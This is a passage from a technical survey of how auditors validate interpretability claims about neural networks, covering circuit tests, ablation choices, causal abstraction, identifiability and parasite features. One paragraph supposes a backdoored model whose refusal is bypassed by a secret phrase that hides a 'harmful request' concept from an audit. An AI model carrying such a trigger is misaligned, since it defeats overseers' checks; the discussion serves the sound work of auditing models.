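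*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) generalises the check into a statistical test. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found signs of social perception in a dead fish. The paper recommends running the whole analysis on randomised networks and asking whether the finding for the real network stands out. In the usual form of such a test, if the real network scores T and R randomised ones score T₁ to T_R, then

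p = (1 + number of randomised scores at least as high as T) / (R + 1)

With 19 randomised networks, the smallest possible p-value is 0.05. The paper calls passing this test a low bar and lists more demanding comparisons, such as a network with one block randomised or a partly trained version. An auditor could use the partly trained version to check whether a suspicious feature arose late in training.

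Auditors can check a method that describes activations in words by withholding the activations and seeing whether the describing model still succeeds. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that, for some evaluation tasks, the describing model could answer from the input text alone. Success on those tasks doesn't show that a description contains any information about the internal state of the model being described.

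### Retraining with a new seed

Training the same kind of model on the same data with a different random seed usually gives a model that is about equally accurate but has different weights. Drake Caraker, Bryan Arnold and David Rhoads, in *The Attribution Impossibility*, ask whether a ranking of features by importance can survive this. Let φⱼ(f) be the overall importance of feature j in model f, such as the average size of its Shapley value over many inputs. They want a ranking to be

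- faithful, so that j ranks above k whenever φⱼ(f) > φₖ(f);
- stable, so that the ranking is the same for every model that training might produce;
- complete, which here means only that it puts every pair of features in order.

No ranking can be complete, stable and faithful if training can produce a model f in which j is more important than k, and another model f′ in which k is more important than j. A complete ranking must place one above the other. If it is also stable, it gives the same order for both models, so it is unfaithful to one of them.

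The argument depends entirely on the assumption that training can put two features in either order. If the features are interchangeable in the data and the training procedure treats them alike, each order is equally likely, so two independently trained models disagree half the time. Correlation alone isn't enough, although the paper's subtitle suggests it is. In the paper's simulations, features with unequal effects never changed places, even at a correlation of 0.95.

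To see how common the problem is, the three researchers trained 20 gradient-boosted tree models on each of 77 public data sets. They counted a data set as unstable if, for at least one pair of correlated features, more than 10% of the models put the pair in the less common order. Of the 77 data sets, 52 (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% for data sets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for those with 20 or more.

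They call 68% conservative because 20 models are too few to catch most pairs right at the threshold. But the survey can also overestimate. A pair whose less common order appears in only 5% of models has a 7.5% chance of crossing the threshold by luck. With ten independent pairs like that, the chance that at least one crosses is 54%, and one is enough to make the data set count. This may explain part of the difference between small and large data sets.

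The escape they recommend is to train many models and average the importances. Interchangeable features then have the same expected importance, and the ranking reports a tie instead of putting them in order. In a simulation with strongly correlated features, averaging 25 models reduced the rate of reversals from between 16% and 19% to between 3% and 4%. Features that differ slightly need more models. To get the order wrong at most 5% of the time, the number of models M has to satisfy

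M ≥ 2.71 · σ²/Δ²

where Δ is the true difference in average importance and σ is how much that difference varies between training runs. For one pair of tumour measurements in a breast cancer data set, this comes to about 120 models.

### Does an audit need stability across retraining?

An auditor who examines one fixed model doesn't need its explanation to match those of nearly equivalent models. If the deployed model relies on x₁ and another relies on x₂, their faithful explanations differ because the models differ. Averaging the explanations would mislead the auditor, since a tie between x₁ and x₂ describes the training procedure rather than the deployed model. Caraker and colleagues say that the theorem concerns the set of nearly equivalent models, not a single deployed one.

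An audit certificate may not hold after the developer updates the model. Suppose an audit finds that a lending model relies mainly on income and much less on the debt-to-income ratio, and the developer then retrains the model every month. If retraining can reverse the importance of these two features, the finding may be false by the next month, even though accuracy is the same. The auditor can repeat the analysis after each update, or certify only the findings that hold across a sample of retrained models.

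Claims about a group of features often carry over between models better than claims about its members. If two features always match in the data, one model may use only the first and another only the second, but the pair's total credit is the same in both models.

It is unclear how much of this applies to language models. The three researchers fine-tuned a small language model five times to classify sentence sentiment, and ranked words by the attention they received from other positions in the network. For 14.5% of neighbouring word pairs, the order was unstable across the five versions. The researchers treat this result as preliminary because attention isn't a Shapley value and the theorem doesn't cover it. Developers are also unlikely to train 25 copies of a frontier model to average their explanations.

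### Changing the description

An explanation also changes when somebody translates it from the model's terms into a person's. In *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) base their definition of interpretability on what such translations should preserve. They think existing definitions are too informal to test, and hypothesise that four conditions, which they call symmetries, are enough to define an interpretable model.

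The first is inference equivariance, which means that the user can predict what the model will do. Let τ translate the model's inputs and outputs into the user's terms, and let h be the user's mental model. The condition is

τ(f(x)) = h(τ(x)) for every x

Suppose an auditor describes a prompt in plain words and predicts from that description that the model will refuse. Running the model on the prompt and describing its reply should give the same result. Checking this for every input is infeasible even when inputs are small, since there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels.

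Information invariance is meant to make the check manageable. It requires a summary z that is much smaller than x but keeps everything in x that is relevant to the output. For a model that decides whether to refuse, z might record a prompt's topic and purpose but drop its exact wording. The user then only has to check predictions for the possible values of z.

Concept-closure invariance requires words to keep their meaning in translation. Translating "black" as "noir" is sound because both words apply to the same objects, while translating it as "un" is not. By this standard, an auditor should label a feature "deception" only if it is active in the cases they would call deception.

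The fourth condition, structural invariance, requires the model to belong to a class of functions that the user can reason about. Barbiero and colleagues give the example of a model whose output is likely to be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A student who can reason only about weighted sums can't reproduce this model, but a researcher who can also reason about a change of slope can.

Barbiero and colleagues use these conditions to disqualify feature attribution, because it works on the original inputs and doesn't guarantee a sufficient summary. They also disqualify sparse autoencoders, because the step from features to output can be an arbitrary function. They look more favourably on concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts that people have named and then compute the output from those concepts.

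They answer the objection that interpretability depends too much on the user to have a mathematical definition by saying that three of the four conditions refer explicitly to a user. They acknowledge that four conditions may not be enough, but say that others can add more. They also think that readers put off by the mathematics can follow the examples.

The second reply comes from *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026), a paper by largely the same group. It derives three symmetries instead of four, from premises about a user with a fixed vocabulary and limited time. Barbiero and colleagues concede that other premises are possible and would give a different theory, much as different postulates give different geometries. That is reasonable, but it means that two auditors can apply the theory correctly and disagree about whether a model is interpretable.

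A safety audit faces a more serious difficulty, because the condition that z keeps everything relevant is itself a claim about every possible x, and an auditor cannot check them all. A concept bottleneck model satisfies part of this condition by design, because its output depends only on the concepts. But a neural network still has to detect those concepts in the input. Suppose a model refuses whenever its network detects the concept "harmful request", and a secret phrase makes the network miss that concept. The auditor can read the refusal rule and will correctly predict the model's behavior on every prompt without the phrase, but would have to find the phrase to learn that the model violates concept-closure invariance.

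The conditions are also stricter than many audit claims require. Swapping "vodka" for "champagne" supported a claim about one word in one message, although nobody could predict the model's replies in general. Of the four conditions, concept-closure invariance is the easiest to apply immediately. An auditor can collect cases of deception and honest error, label them without looking at the model's activations, and count how often the "deception" feature matches the labels.

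## When does a description of a network's mechanism count as valid?

An auditor who relies on a claim about a mechanism has to test its intermediate steps as well as the result. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) counts a mechanistic explanation as valid if it is about the network itself, refers to things that exist inside it, traces a continuous chain of causes, and makes predictions that could fail. The claim that Opus 4.6 got the number 491 from an earlier calculation meets most of these conditions, but the steps it describes were found in a replacement network and may not exist in the model itself.

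These conditions describe the form of an explanation but not how accurate it has to be. Researchers measure accuracy by intervening on the network, and they disagree about which interventions to use.

### Three tests for a circuit

The best-studied circuit in a language model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right next word is "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for the parts of GPT-2 small that do this. This early language model has 144 attention heads, components that move information between word positions. The researchers measured performance by the logit difference, which is the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. The difference averaged 3.56, and the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time.

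The circuit has 26 attention heads. Some of them detect that "John" appears twice. Others use this information to steer attention away from "John", and a group called name movers copies the remaining name to the output.

Let F(M) be the average logit difference of the whole model, and F(C) the average when the researchers ablate every head outside the circuit C. Circuit faithfulness requires

|F(M) − F(C)| to be small.

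The gap between the model's score and the circuit's was 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance. This measure is narrower than faithfulness in general because it compares performance on only one task. The test also left the layers between the attention heads running, and the model can't do the task without them.

A circuit can be faithful and still leave out half the mechanism. Suppose a model has two separate pathways, A and B, and either one is enough to produce a logit difference of 3. Pathway A alone matches the whole model perfectly. But if we ablate A in both, the circuit has nothing left and scores 0, while the model still scores 3 by using B. Circuit completeness therefore requires

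|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| to be small for every set K of parts of C,

where "\ K" means that K is ablated too.

Minimality requires the circuit to contain nothing superfluous. A part v passes if there is some set K for which

|F(C \ K) − F(C \ (K ∪ {v}))| is large.

The set K is needed because circuits can contain redundant parts. In a circuit that contains both A and B, removing one piece of A doesn't change the score as long as B works. If we ablate B first, removing the same piece lowers the score from 3 to 0.

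GPT-2 small has backup heads. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over their function. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit. They could not test every K, since 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Random subsets and whole groups of similar heads gave small gaps. But when they built K one head at a time, choosing heads to widen the gap, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's full performance. The circuit is therefore incomplete by the researchers' own criterion. Every part passed the minimality test, though some contributed only about 1% of the original logit difference.

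Faithfulness alone would have favoured a simpler but worse circuit that left out the backup heads. Its gap was only 0.1, even though testing random subsets easily showed that it was incomplete. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, ran a related test on the same task, restoring the activations of chosen heads after changing the prompt. Restoring three heads recovered 96.4% of the original behaviour and restoring thirteen recovered 97.2%, so the score hardly distinguishes a small part of the mechanism from a much fuller account.

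Later work often puts the scores on a common scale, as in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026):

faithfulness = [F(C) − F(∅)] / [F(M) − F(∅)]

circuit completeness = [F(M \ C) − F(∅)] / [F(M) − F(∅)]

Here F(∅) is performance with everything ablated. A perfect circuit scores 1 for faithfulness and 0 for circuit completeness. The completeness score takes little compute because it uses only one K, the whole circuit. It would reveal the missing pathway B, but it could easily miss the backup heads. Ablating the whole circuit also removes the heads that detect the repeated name, and the backup heads presumably need their output to copy the right name.

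### The same neurons under two ablations

All these scores depend on what replaces the ablated activations. Wang and colleagues replaced each head's output with its average over sentences that contain three different names. One name is always repeated in the original sentences, so an average over those would have preserved information about the repetition that the circuit has to detect.

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) ablated the same neurons in two ways and got opposite results. The small language model Qwen3-0.6B answered questions about capitals by choosing between two cities. When Yavuz set 12 selected neurons (single units in the network) to zero, the model's margin in favour of the right answer fell by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had no effect. The effect also appeared on rephrased and new questions. But replacing the selected neurons'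 activations with the values they took on other capital questions changed almost nothing, even though the zeroing results look like good evidence that these neurons help the model to recall capitals.

Both results are correct. The neurons' activations had a typical size of 2.53 and usually differed by only 0.12 from their average on other questions. Zeroing a neuron therefore changes its activation by about 2.5, while swapping in a value from another question changes it by about 0.1. The model depends on the neurons' steady output, but Yavuz found no evidence that this output carries information about the particular question.

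| Replacement | What it removes | What a drop in performance shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | Everything, including a constant signal | The model needs some output from the component |
| Average over reference inputs | Whatever varies across those inputs | The model needs the part that varies |
| Value from another input | Whatever distinguishes the two inputs | The model needs that difference |

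The ablations sometimes give similar results. Yavuz also tried questions that combine two facts, such as who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King. For neurons selected for those questions, substituting values from a different question did about as much damage as setting them to zero. The study is small, with at most 11 such questions per model and no model above 1.7 billion parameters.

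Whole circuits can also fail when the ablation method changes. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports circuits found by swapping in activations from altered prompts. When average values were swapped in instead, the accuracy of some circuits fell to 0.00, while a circuit for the same task in another model kept an accuracy of 0.92. Circuits that survived a change of ablation generally included most of the network, which makes them poor explanations. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tested whether circuits work better on the kind of input they were extracted from. They had a statistically significant advantage on that input in every model when the ablation used resampled values. The advantage was not significant in any model when the ablation used averages, and it vanished when the ablation used zeros.

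The replacement value is only one choice among several. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six:

- how finely to divide the network;
- whether to ablate components, connections or whole paths;
- what value to put in;
- at which word positions;
- whether to destroy the right information or restore it;
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else.

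In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices. They report several checks instead of a single score, because changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of methods for finding circuits.

Miller and colleagues don't recommend a single ablation as correct, since the task a circuit has to perform depends on the ablation used. An auditor should pick the one that removes what the claim is about. For the early result 491, swapping in activations from the problem whose answer is 487 does this, because it changes the number and leaves most other things unchanged. Zeroing the components might stop the model from reporting any number, which would be much weaker evidence.

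### Predicting the result of a swap

A swap can also show whether a proposed algorithm predicts the network's new output. Causal abstraction is the claim that interventions on a simple algorithm match corresponding interventions on the network. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu et al., 2021) explains this with a network that adds three digits, x, y and z. The proposed algorithm computes S = x + y and then adds z. An alignment map, which translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables, links S to the activations at some location L in the network.

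An interchange intervention can test this. We run the network on (4, 5, 6) and record the activations at L. Then we run it on (1, 2, 3), but overwrite L with the recorded activations. In the algorithm, the same swap sets S to 4 + 5 = 9, and adding z = 3 gives 12. If L holds x + y, the network should output 12 instead of 6.

One swap is not enough to show that a description of the mechanism is valid. The table shows what the network would output if L held a different value, for two choices of the second input.

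| What L holds | Swap from (4, 5, 6) | Swap from (4, 7, 5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |
| x | 9 | 9 |
| x + y | 12 | 14 |
| x + z | 12 | 11 |
| y + z | 12 | 13 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 16 |

The swap from (4, 5, 6) can't show which two digits the network has added, because each digit rises by 3. The swap from (4, 7, 5) separates all six possibilities. Three digits from 0 to 9 give 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs of inputs, so one could test every pair. Geiger and colleagues show that if the network's outputs match the algorithm's every time, and the same holds for the location that stores z, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

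For larger models, researchers sample pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy:

accuracy = pairs on which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction / pairs tested

Geiger and colleagues applied the method to networks that decide whether one sentence follows from another, using sentences full of words such as "every", "no" and "not". A network based on the language model BERT was right 88% of the time and partly matched an algorithm from logic, while a weaker network was right 46% of the time and showed no such structure.

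Interchange intervention accuracy also depends on the swaps used. In a network that reads handwritten digits, Asiaee compressed one layer from 512 units to 256. The compressed version matched the original on 98.4% of tests when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but on only 55.9% when the chance was 50%. A report of the accuracy should therefore describe the swaps, just as a report of an attribution should state its baseline.

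The accuracy score also needs a margin of error. Researchers often watch the score as the tests run and stop when it looks good, which makes ordinary confidence intervals too optimistic. Asiaee's bounds remain valid under this practice, and 342 tests were enough to establish an accuracy of at least 95% for the milder swaps. Asiaee notes that such a bound doesn't show whether the algorithm captures the causal structure of interest.

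### Causal scrubbing

In 2022, Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced causal scrubbing, which uses swaps that should not change the output if the description is right. In the addition example, (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 9) have the same value of x + y. If L holds only that sum, overwriting L with its activations from (2, 1, 9) should leave the output for (1, 2, 3) at 6. If L also holds z and the network uses it, the output will change.

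The full method does this separately for every path from input to output, so that each path can receive activations from a different input. Miller and colleagues point out that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, which often makes the method impractical.

### Four axioms

Causal scrubbing and interchange intervention accuracy both compare final outputs. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, object that this doesn't directly confirm that the network's intermediate steps match those in the description. They propose four axioms for checking every step.

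The network is a chain of components. On input x, let aᵢ be its activations after component i, and let a₀ be x itself. The description is a chain of the same length, with steps h₁, h₂ and so on, that works on symbols a person can read. Two kinds of function translate between them:

- the abstraction function αᵢ turns the activations aᵢ into symbols;
- the concretization function γᵢ turns symbols back into activations that the rest of the network can use.

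Let sᵢ be the symbols we get by running the first i steps of the description on the translated input α₀(x). Let Rᵢ(a) be the network's output when its remaining components start from activations a, so the network's normal output is Rᵢ(aᵢ). For every i, each equation below must hold with probability at least 1 − ε when x is drawn from a stated distribution of inputs.

| Axiom | In words | Equation |
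| --- | --- | --- |
| Prefix equivalence | Run from the start, the description reaches the same state as the network | αᵢ(aᵢ) = sᵢ |
| Component equivalence | Given the network's actual state before step i, the description gets the next state right | αᵢ(aᵢ) = hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(aᵢ₋₁)) |
| Prefix replaceability | Replacing the network's first i components with the description leaves the output alone | Rᵢ(γᵢ(sᵢ)) = Rᵢ(aᵢ) |
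| Component replaceability | Replacing component i alone leaves the output alone | Rᵢ(γᵢ(hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(aᵢ₋₁)))) = Rᵢ(aᵢ) |

Suppose the addition network has two components, one that forms x + y and one that adds z. On (1, 2, 3), the description's state after the first step is a sum of 3 and a remaining digit of 3, and its final answer is 6. Now suppose the network's activations mistakenly represent a sum of 4, so it outputs 7. Component equivalence still holds at the second step, because adding 3 to the network's sum of 4 gives 7, but prefix equivalence fails, because the description run from the start gives 6.

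Comparing states can reveal differences that swaps miss. If a location in the network holds 1/x but is described as holding x, every swap still gives the predicted result, because each number determines the other. The new axioms can rule out this description if α must be linear, because no linear function turns 1/x into x for more than two values. If α can be any function, it can convert 1/x to x, and the description passes. An auditor should therefore check how much of the computation the translation functions perform.

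### How errors add up

Checking each component separately is not enough. Suppose a description has twelve steps, and each step is wrong on 5% of inputs when it starts from the network's actual state. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which the description, run from the start, agrees with the network after step i. If the two agree after step i − 1, and step i is right on that input, they still agree after step i. Each step can therefore lose at most another 5% of inputs:

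pᵢ ≥ pᵢ₋₁ − 0.05, so pᵢ ≥ 1 − 0.05i

After twelve steps the guarantee is 1 − 0.6, or 40% agreement. After twenty steps it is zero. This is the worst case, in which every step fails on different inputs. If the errors were independent, agreement would be 0.95¹², or about 54%, and if every step failed on the same inputs it would be 95%. An auditor can't tell from the component results alone which of these is closest, so the prefix axioms need their own tests. Replaceability lacks even this kind of guarantee without strong extra assumptions, such as that every component of the network is invertible.

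### A network that solves logic puzzles

Palumbo and colleagues tried the axioms on a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) that they had trained on a logic problem called 2-SAT. A 2-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which is met when at least one of its two conditions holds, such as "x₀ is true or x₂ is false". The formula is satisfiable if some assignment of true and false to the variables meets every clause. Their formulas had ten clauses and up to five variables, and the two-layer network classified 99.76% of test formulas correctly.

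They concluded that the network works by brute force:

1. The first layer parses the formula into a list of clauses.
2. In the second layer, 34 neurons check whether the formula holds under particular assignments, of which there are 32.
3. If any of these neurons is active enough, the network answers "satisfiable".

Two kinds of rules describe the 34 neurons. The simpler kind lists assignments, any one of which should activate the neuron. The more complex kind is a small decision tree, which can also specify assignments that leave the neuron inactive.

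The table gives ε as a percentage. Each figure is the upper end of a one-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion, so the observed error rate was lower.

| Axiom | Parsing | Neurons, trees | Neurons, simple rules | Final answer, trees | Final answer, simple rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prefix equivalence | 0.004 | 18.2 | 30.9 | 1.28 | 0.29 |
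| Component equivalence | 0.004 | 18.2 | 30.9 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Prefix replaceability | 4.18 | 1.28 | 0.29 | 1.28 | 0.29 |
| Component replaceability | 4.18 | 1.28 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

The smallest figure, 0.004%, is the upper limit on the error rate after 80,000 test formulas with no errors. For n tests with no errors, solving (1 − ε)ⁿ = 0.05 for ε gives a limit of about 3/n.

The two descriptions of the neurons show why the internal checks matter. The simple rules are worse than the trees at predicting which neurons are active, with an error of up to 30.9% against 18.2%. But they are better at predicting the final answer, so an auditor who compared only outputs would have chosen the less accurate account of the mechanism. The equivalence test is strict, since one wrong neuron out of 34 counts as a failure.

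The figures also depend on the researchers' choices. They treated "A or B" and "B or A" as the same clause, which is reasonable because the order has no logical meaning and makes little difference to the second layer. If the order had counted, ε for parsing would have been 84.9%. Their abstraction function counts a neuron as active above 0.5, but their concretization function sets active neurons to 2. Without this boost, replacing the first two components changes the output for up to 24.9% of formulas with the trees and 13.5% with the simple rules. The network seems to rely on moderate activity in several neurons at once, which the description reduces to a plain "or". The replaceability errors are therefore low partly because the concretization function uses stronger activations than the network's own.

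To see which axioms would reveal a planted error, they also altered the description's parsing step so that it replaced each clause with a random one 1% of the time. Component equivalence got worse for parsing but stayed the same for the later steps. Prefix equivalence got worse throughout, with its error rate rising from 18.2% to 21.2% for the neurons and from 1.28% to 3.15% for the final answer. Most of the errors disappeared before the end because the final "or" often gives the same answer even when a few neurons are wrong. The worst-case calculation would have made the description look less reliable than it is.

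### A network that adds on a clock

The other case study uses a network that Neel Nanda and colleagues had explained in 2023. It adds two numbers modulo 113, so counting restarts from 0 at 113, as it does on a clock at 12. According to their explanation, the network represents each number a by the sines and cosines of wa for five frequencies w. It combines these into the sines and cosines of w(a + b) using the usual trigonometric identities. It then outputs the number c for which the sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over the five frequencies is largest, which is the right answer.

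Palumbo and colleagues report an ε of 0.0335%, which again means they found no mismatches, on about 8,900 test inputs. Nanda and colleagues had published evidence similar to what the two component axioms require but none for the prefix axioms, so the new tests strengthen their explanation.

But this result depends heavily on what counts as a match. Sines and cosines are continuous, so two calculations almost never agree to the last decimal place. Palumbo and colleagues rounded the first component's values to three decimal places. For the second component, they treated two states as equal if both had the same effect on everything that follows. When they instead rounded the second component's values to one decimal place, ε rose to 1, its maximum. The perfect match therefore shows that the description's intermediate state works as well as the network's, which is close to what comparing outputs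 would show. It doesn't show that the network holds exactly those sines and cosines. The researchers acknowledge this trade-off.

### Applying the axioms to larger models

The axioms require discrete states and discrete outputs, such as the single most likely next word. A language model that writes whole paragraphs has too many possible outputs for exact equality to be useful. An auditor could sort replies into "refuses" and "complies", but the axioms would then cover only that distinction.

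Each ε also applies to only one distribution of inputs. The 2-SAT results are for random formulas of a fixed size, and an average over random inputs is weak evidence about rare ones. Both networks are tiny, with one or two layers, and each does a single task that people already know how to solve. Nobody has shown that a description of a frontier model's behaviour can satisfy all four axioms.

Palumbo and colleagues regard the axioms as necessary but perhaps not sufficient. If two components do the same job in parallel, the axioms can miss a faulty description of one, because replacing that component with its description may change nothing while the other still works. They sketch a stronger axiom that covers replacing any set of components at once, but have no efficient way to test it. They also suggest that a good description should compile into a network with the same structure as the original,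 and leave this to future work. More than one description may also pass every test.

They considered applying the axioms to the circuit that completes "John gave a drink to", but Wang and colleagues' account doesn't specify how the model combines the outputs of several heads that do the same job. It also doesn't specify whether the heads that steer attention away from "John" pass on the name itself, its position in the sentence, or both. Someone would have to choose between these possibilities before there was a step hᵢ to test.

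## Can several different mechanisms pass the same tests?

Two auditors could study the same behaviour in the same model and describe different mechanisms that both pass every test they had agreed on. Identifiability would rule this out. In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data and the modelling assumptions leave only one possible value for its parameters. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, call explanations identifiable under a given standard of validity if only one explanation of a behaviour can meet it. They count two explanations as incompatible if they have the same aim and simplify the network in the same way, but propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

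### Every explanation of a tiny network

A large network has too many possible explanations to list, so Méloux and colleagues used networks small enough for a computer to try every explanation. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

Their first search began by running every possible circuit on its own, with the rest of the network removed, and 85 of them computed XOR correctly every time. They then looked for ways to read each circuit as a set of logic gates such as AND and OR. A reading was valid if each neuron's gate followed consistently from the gates before it. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 valid readings each, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

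One circuit can have several interpretations, even with only two neurons. For example, let p = 2x₁ + x₂ and q = x₁ + 2x₂, and suppose later layers compute XOR from p and q.

| x₁, x₂ | p | q | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Two readings of neurons p and q fit all four inputs. In the first, a neuron counts as "on" at 2 or above, so p represents x₁, q represents x₂, and the later layers compute the whole XOR. In the second, p counts as on at 1 or above and q only at 3, so p computes OR, q computes AND, and the later layers compute "OR but not AND".

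Swapping activations can distinguish these two readings because they predict different outputs. Suppose we run the network on (0, 1) but overwrite p with 3, its value on (1, 1). On the first reading, the network now treats both inputs as 1, so the output should be 0. On the second, OR is still 1 and AND is still 0, so the output should be 1.

But swaps didn't single out one algorithm in the real network. In their second search, Méloux and colleagues took two algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network where every swap gave the result the algorithm predicted. They found 159 such alignments, including some for each algorithm. They tested only two of the 56 formulas of the permitted depth that compute XOR, and testing the others could only have raised the count.

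The totals overstate the problem. A circuit could qualify without being minimal, so some of the 85 circuits may differ only by a superfluous neuron, and many of the 159 alignments put the same algorithm in different places. Still, two different algorithms both had perfect interchange intervention accuracy, the score researchers use to choose between algorithms.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median count rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one alignment. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the count, up to about four gates, so models that have to do many things may have fewer explanations. But in a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, the researchers found 3,209 valid circuits in the last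 few layers alone.

### Any network, any algorithm

Researchers usually allow only linear alignment maps between a network and an algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function. They proved that any network can then be matched to any algorithm for the same task, so that every swap between real inputs gives the result the algorithm predicts. The theorem has five assumptions:

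- one could list the possible inputs one by one, as with all finite strings of text;
- different inputs produce different activations at every layer;
- at every layer, there is some activation that leads to each possible output;
- the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a neuron to spare in each layer;
- the network gives the right answer on every input.

The proof builds the map layer by layer. In the example of the network that adds three digits, the algorithm computes S = x + y and then adds z. No two inputs share an activation, so the activation for (1, 2, 3) identifies the input, and the map can translate it into two parts, "S = 3" and "the input was (1, 2, 3)". An intervention then replaces S = 3 with S = 9, taken from the input (4, 5, 6). S = 9 never occurs with (1, 2, 3) in normal operation, because 1 + 2 is not 9, so we can map this combination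 back to an unused activation from which the network outputs 12. That matches the algorithm's result, 9 + 3. This works even if the network never computes x + y, because the map computes it.

The theorem shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn one. They used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and the task was to complete sentences such as "John gave a drink to". The algorithm has one inner variable, which records the order of the names. With an eight-layer non-linear map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% on models with random weights, which can't do the task. This is possible because the score counts only runs with a swap, and in those runs the map can do the computation that the model can't.

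In a smaller network, the choice of map changed the apparent location of a variable. The network computes whether "x₁ equals x₂" and "x₃ equals x₄" are both true or both false. With linear maps, alignment accuracy fell sharply at the third layer, which an auditor might take to mean that the network no longer uses those variables at that point. With non-linear maps, accuracy did not fall. Even with random weights, the network could be aligned with over 80% accuracy.

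Learning a map has limits in practice. One algorithm for the smaller task stayed at about 50% with every map, probably because the maps were too small. The non-linear map for the language models failed when the test sentences used names absent from the training sentences.

### What a linear map assumes

Allowing only linear maps makes a high score informative again. In the 410-million-parameter model, the accuracy of linear maps rose with the model's skill and came close to 100% only at the end of training, as we would expect if the test measures the model rather than the map.

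But allowing only linear maps assumes that the model stores information linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence against this, including language models that represent the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix. An auditor who allows only linear maps may reject the right algorithm because the model stores a variable in some other form, while one who allows every map can't reject any algorithm. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, and they have no general solution. They suggest using linear maps where there is reason to think the model stores information linearly, and otherwise trading off a map's accuracy against its complexity. People who train probes, small classifiers that read a variable off a model's activations, argued about the same trade-off for years without settling it.

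One could be stricter still and require each variable of the algorithm to have its own block of the network's variables. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that without this requirement, agreement under interventions doesn't show where the network represents each variable. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, maps that assigned whole neurons to variables generally scored worst.

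### Parasite features

Linear maps can also confirm a false description. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) begins with a thought experiment about a language model that handles English grammar correctly. The model is given one extra neuron, which records whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman but isn't connected to anything that could affect the output.

In a numerical example, the activation is (g, n). The new neuron's value, g, is −1 for a man and +1 for a woman, and n is the model's own signal for singular or plural. The model writes "are" if n is positive and "is" if it is negative. "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" are both singular, with n = −0.5.

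Someone now tests the false claim that a woman as subject makes the verb plural, using a map that reads activations along the diagonal between g and n. Replacing the diagonal component of the man's sentence with the woman's changes its activations from (−1, −0.5) to (0, 0.5), and the model writes "are". The opposite swap changes the woman's sentence from (1, −0.5) to (0, −1.5), and the model writes "is". Both results fit the claim even though the model never uses g, because the swap carries the gender signal into n.

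Sutter and colleagues call such a false variable a parasite feature. They prove that an invertible linear map can produce a parasite feature if one direction in the activations separates the inputs into two groups, another direction controls the output, and the groups are compact and far enough apart. A similar theorem holds for pure rotations under stricter conditions.

An auditor could refute the claim about gender by running the model, which writes "is" after "The woman next to the counter". Addition is a harder case because the suspect description predicts the right answers. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy. One hypothesis, from a benchmark for interpretability methods, is that it uses a variable for carrying the one, as children do at school. If so, replacing the variable's value in 27 + 64 with its "no carry" value from 18 + 11 should change the answer from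 91 to 81. Rotations alone couldn't produce this change reliably, but a rotation followed by a linear map on only two dimensions could.

The researchers then found that one diagonal of those two dimensions separated sums with a carry from sums without one, while moving along the perpendicular diagonal raised or lowered the answer by ten. They could also link the carry signal to changes of other sizes, which no carrying step would produce. When they deleted both dimensions, accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Nearly half of random two-digit sums need a carry, so a model that relied on these dimensions should have done far worse, unless other parts took over. For genuine subject-verb agreement, by contrast, the same kind of map placed singular and plural sentences in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs.

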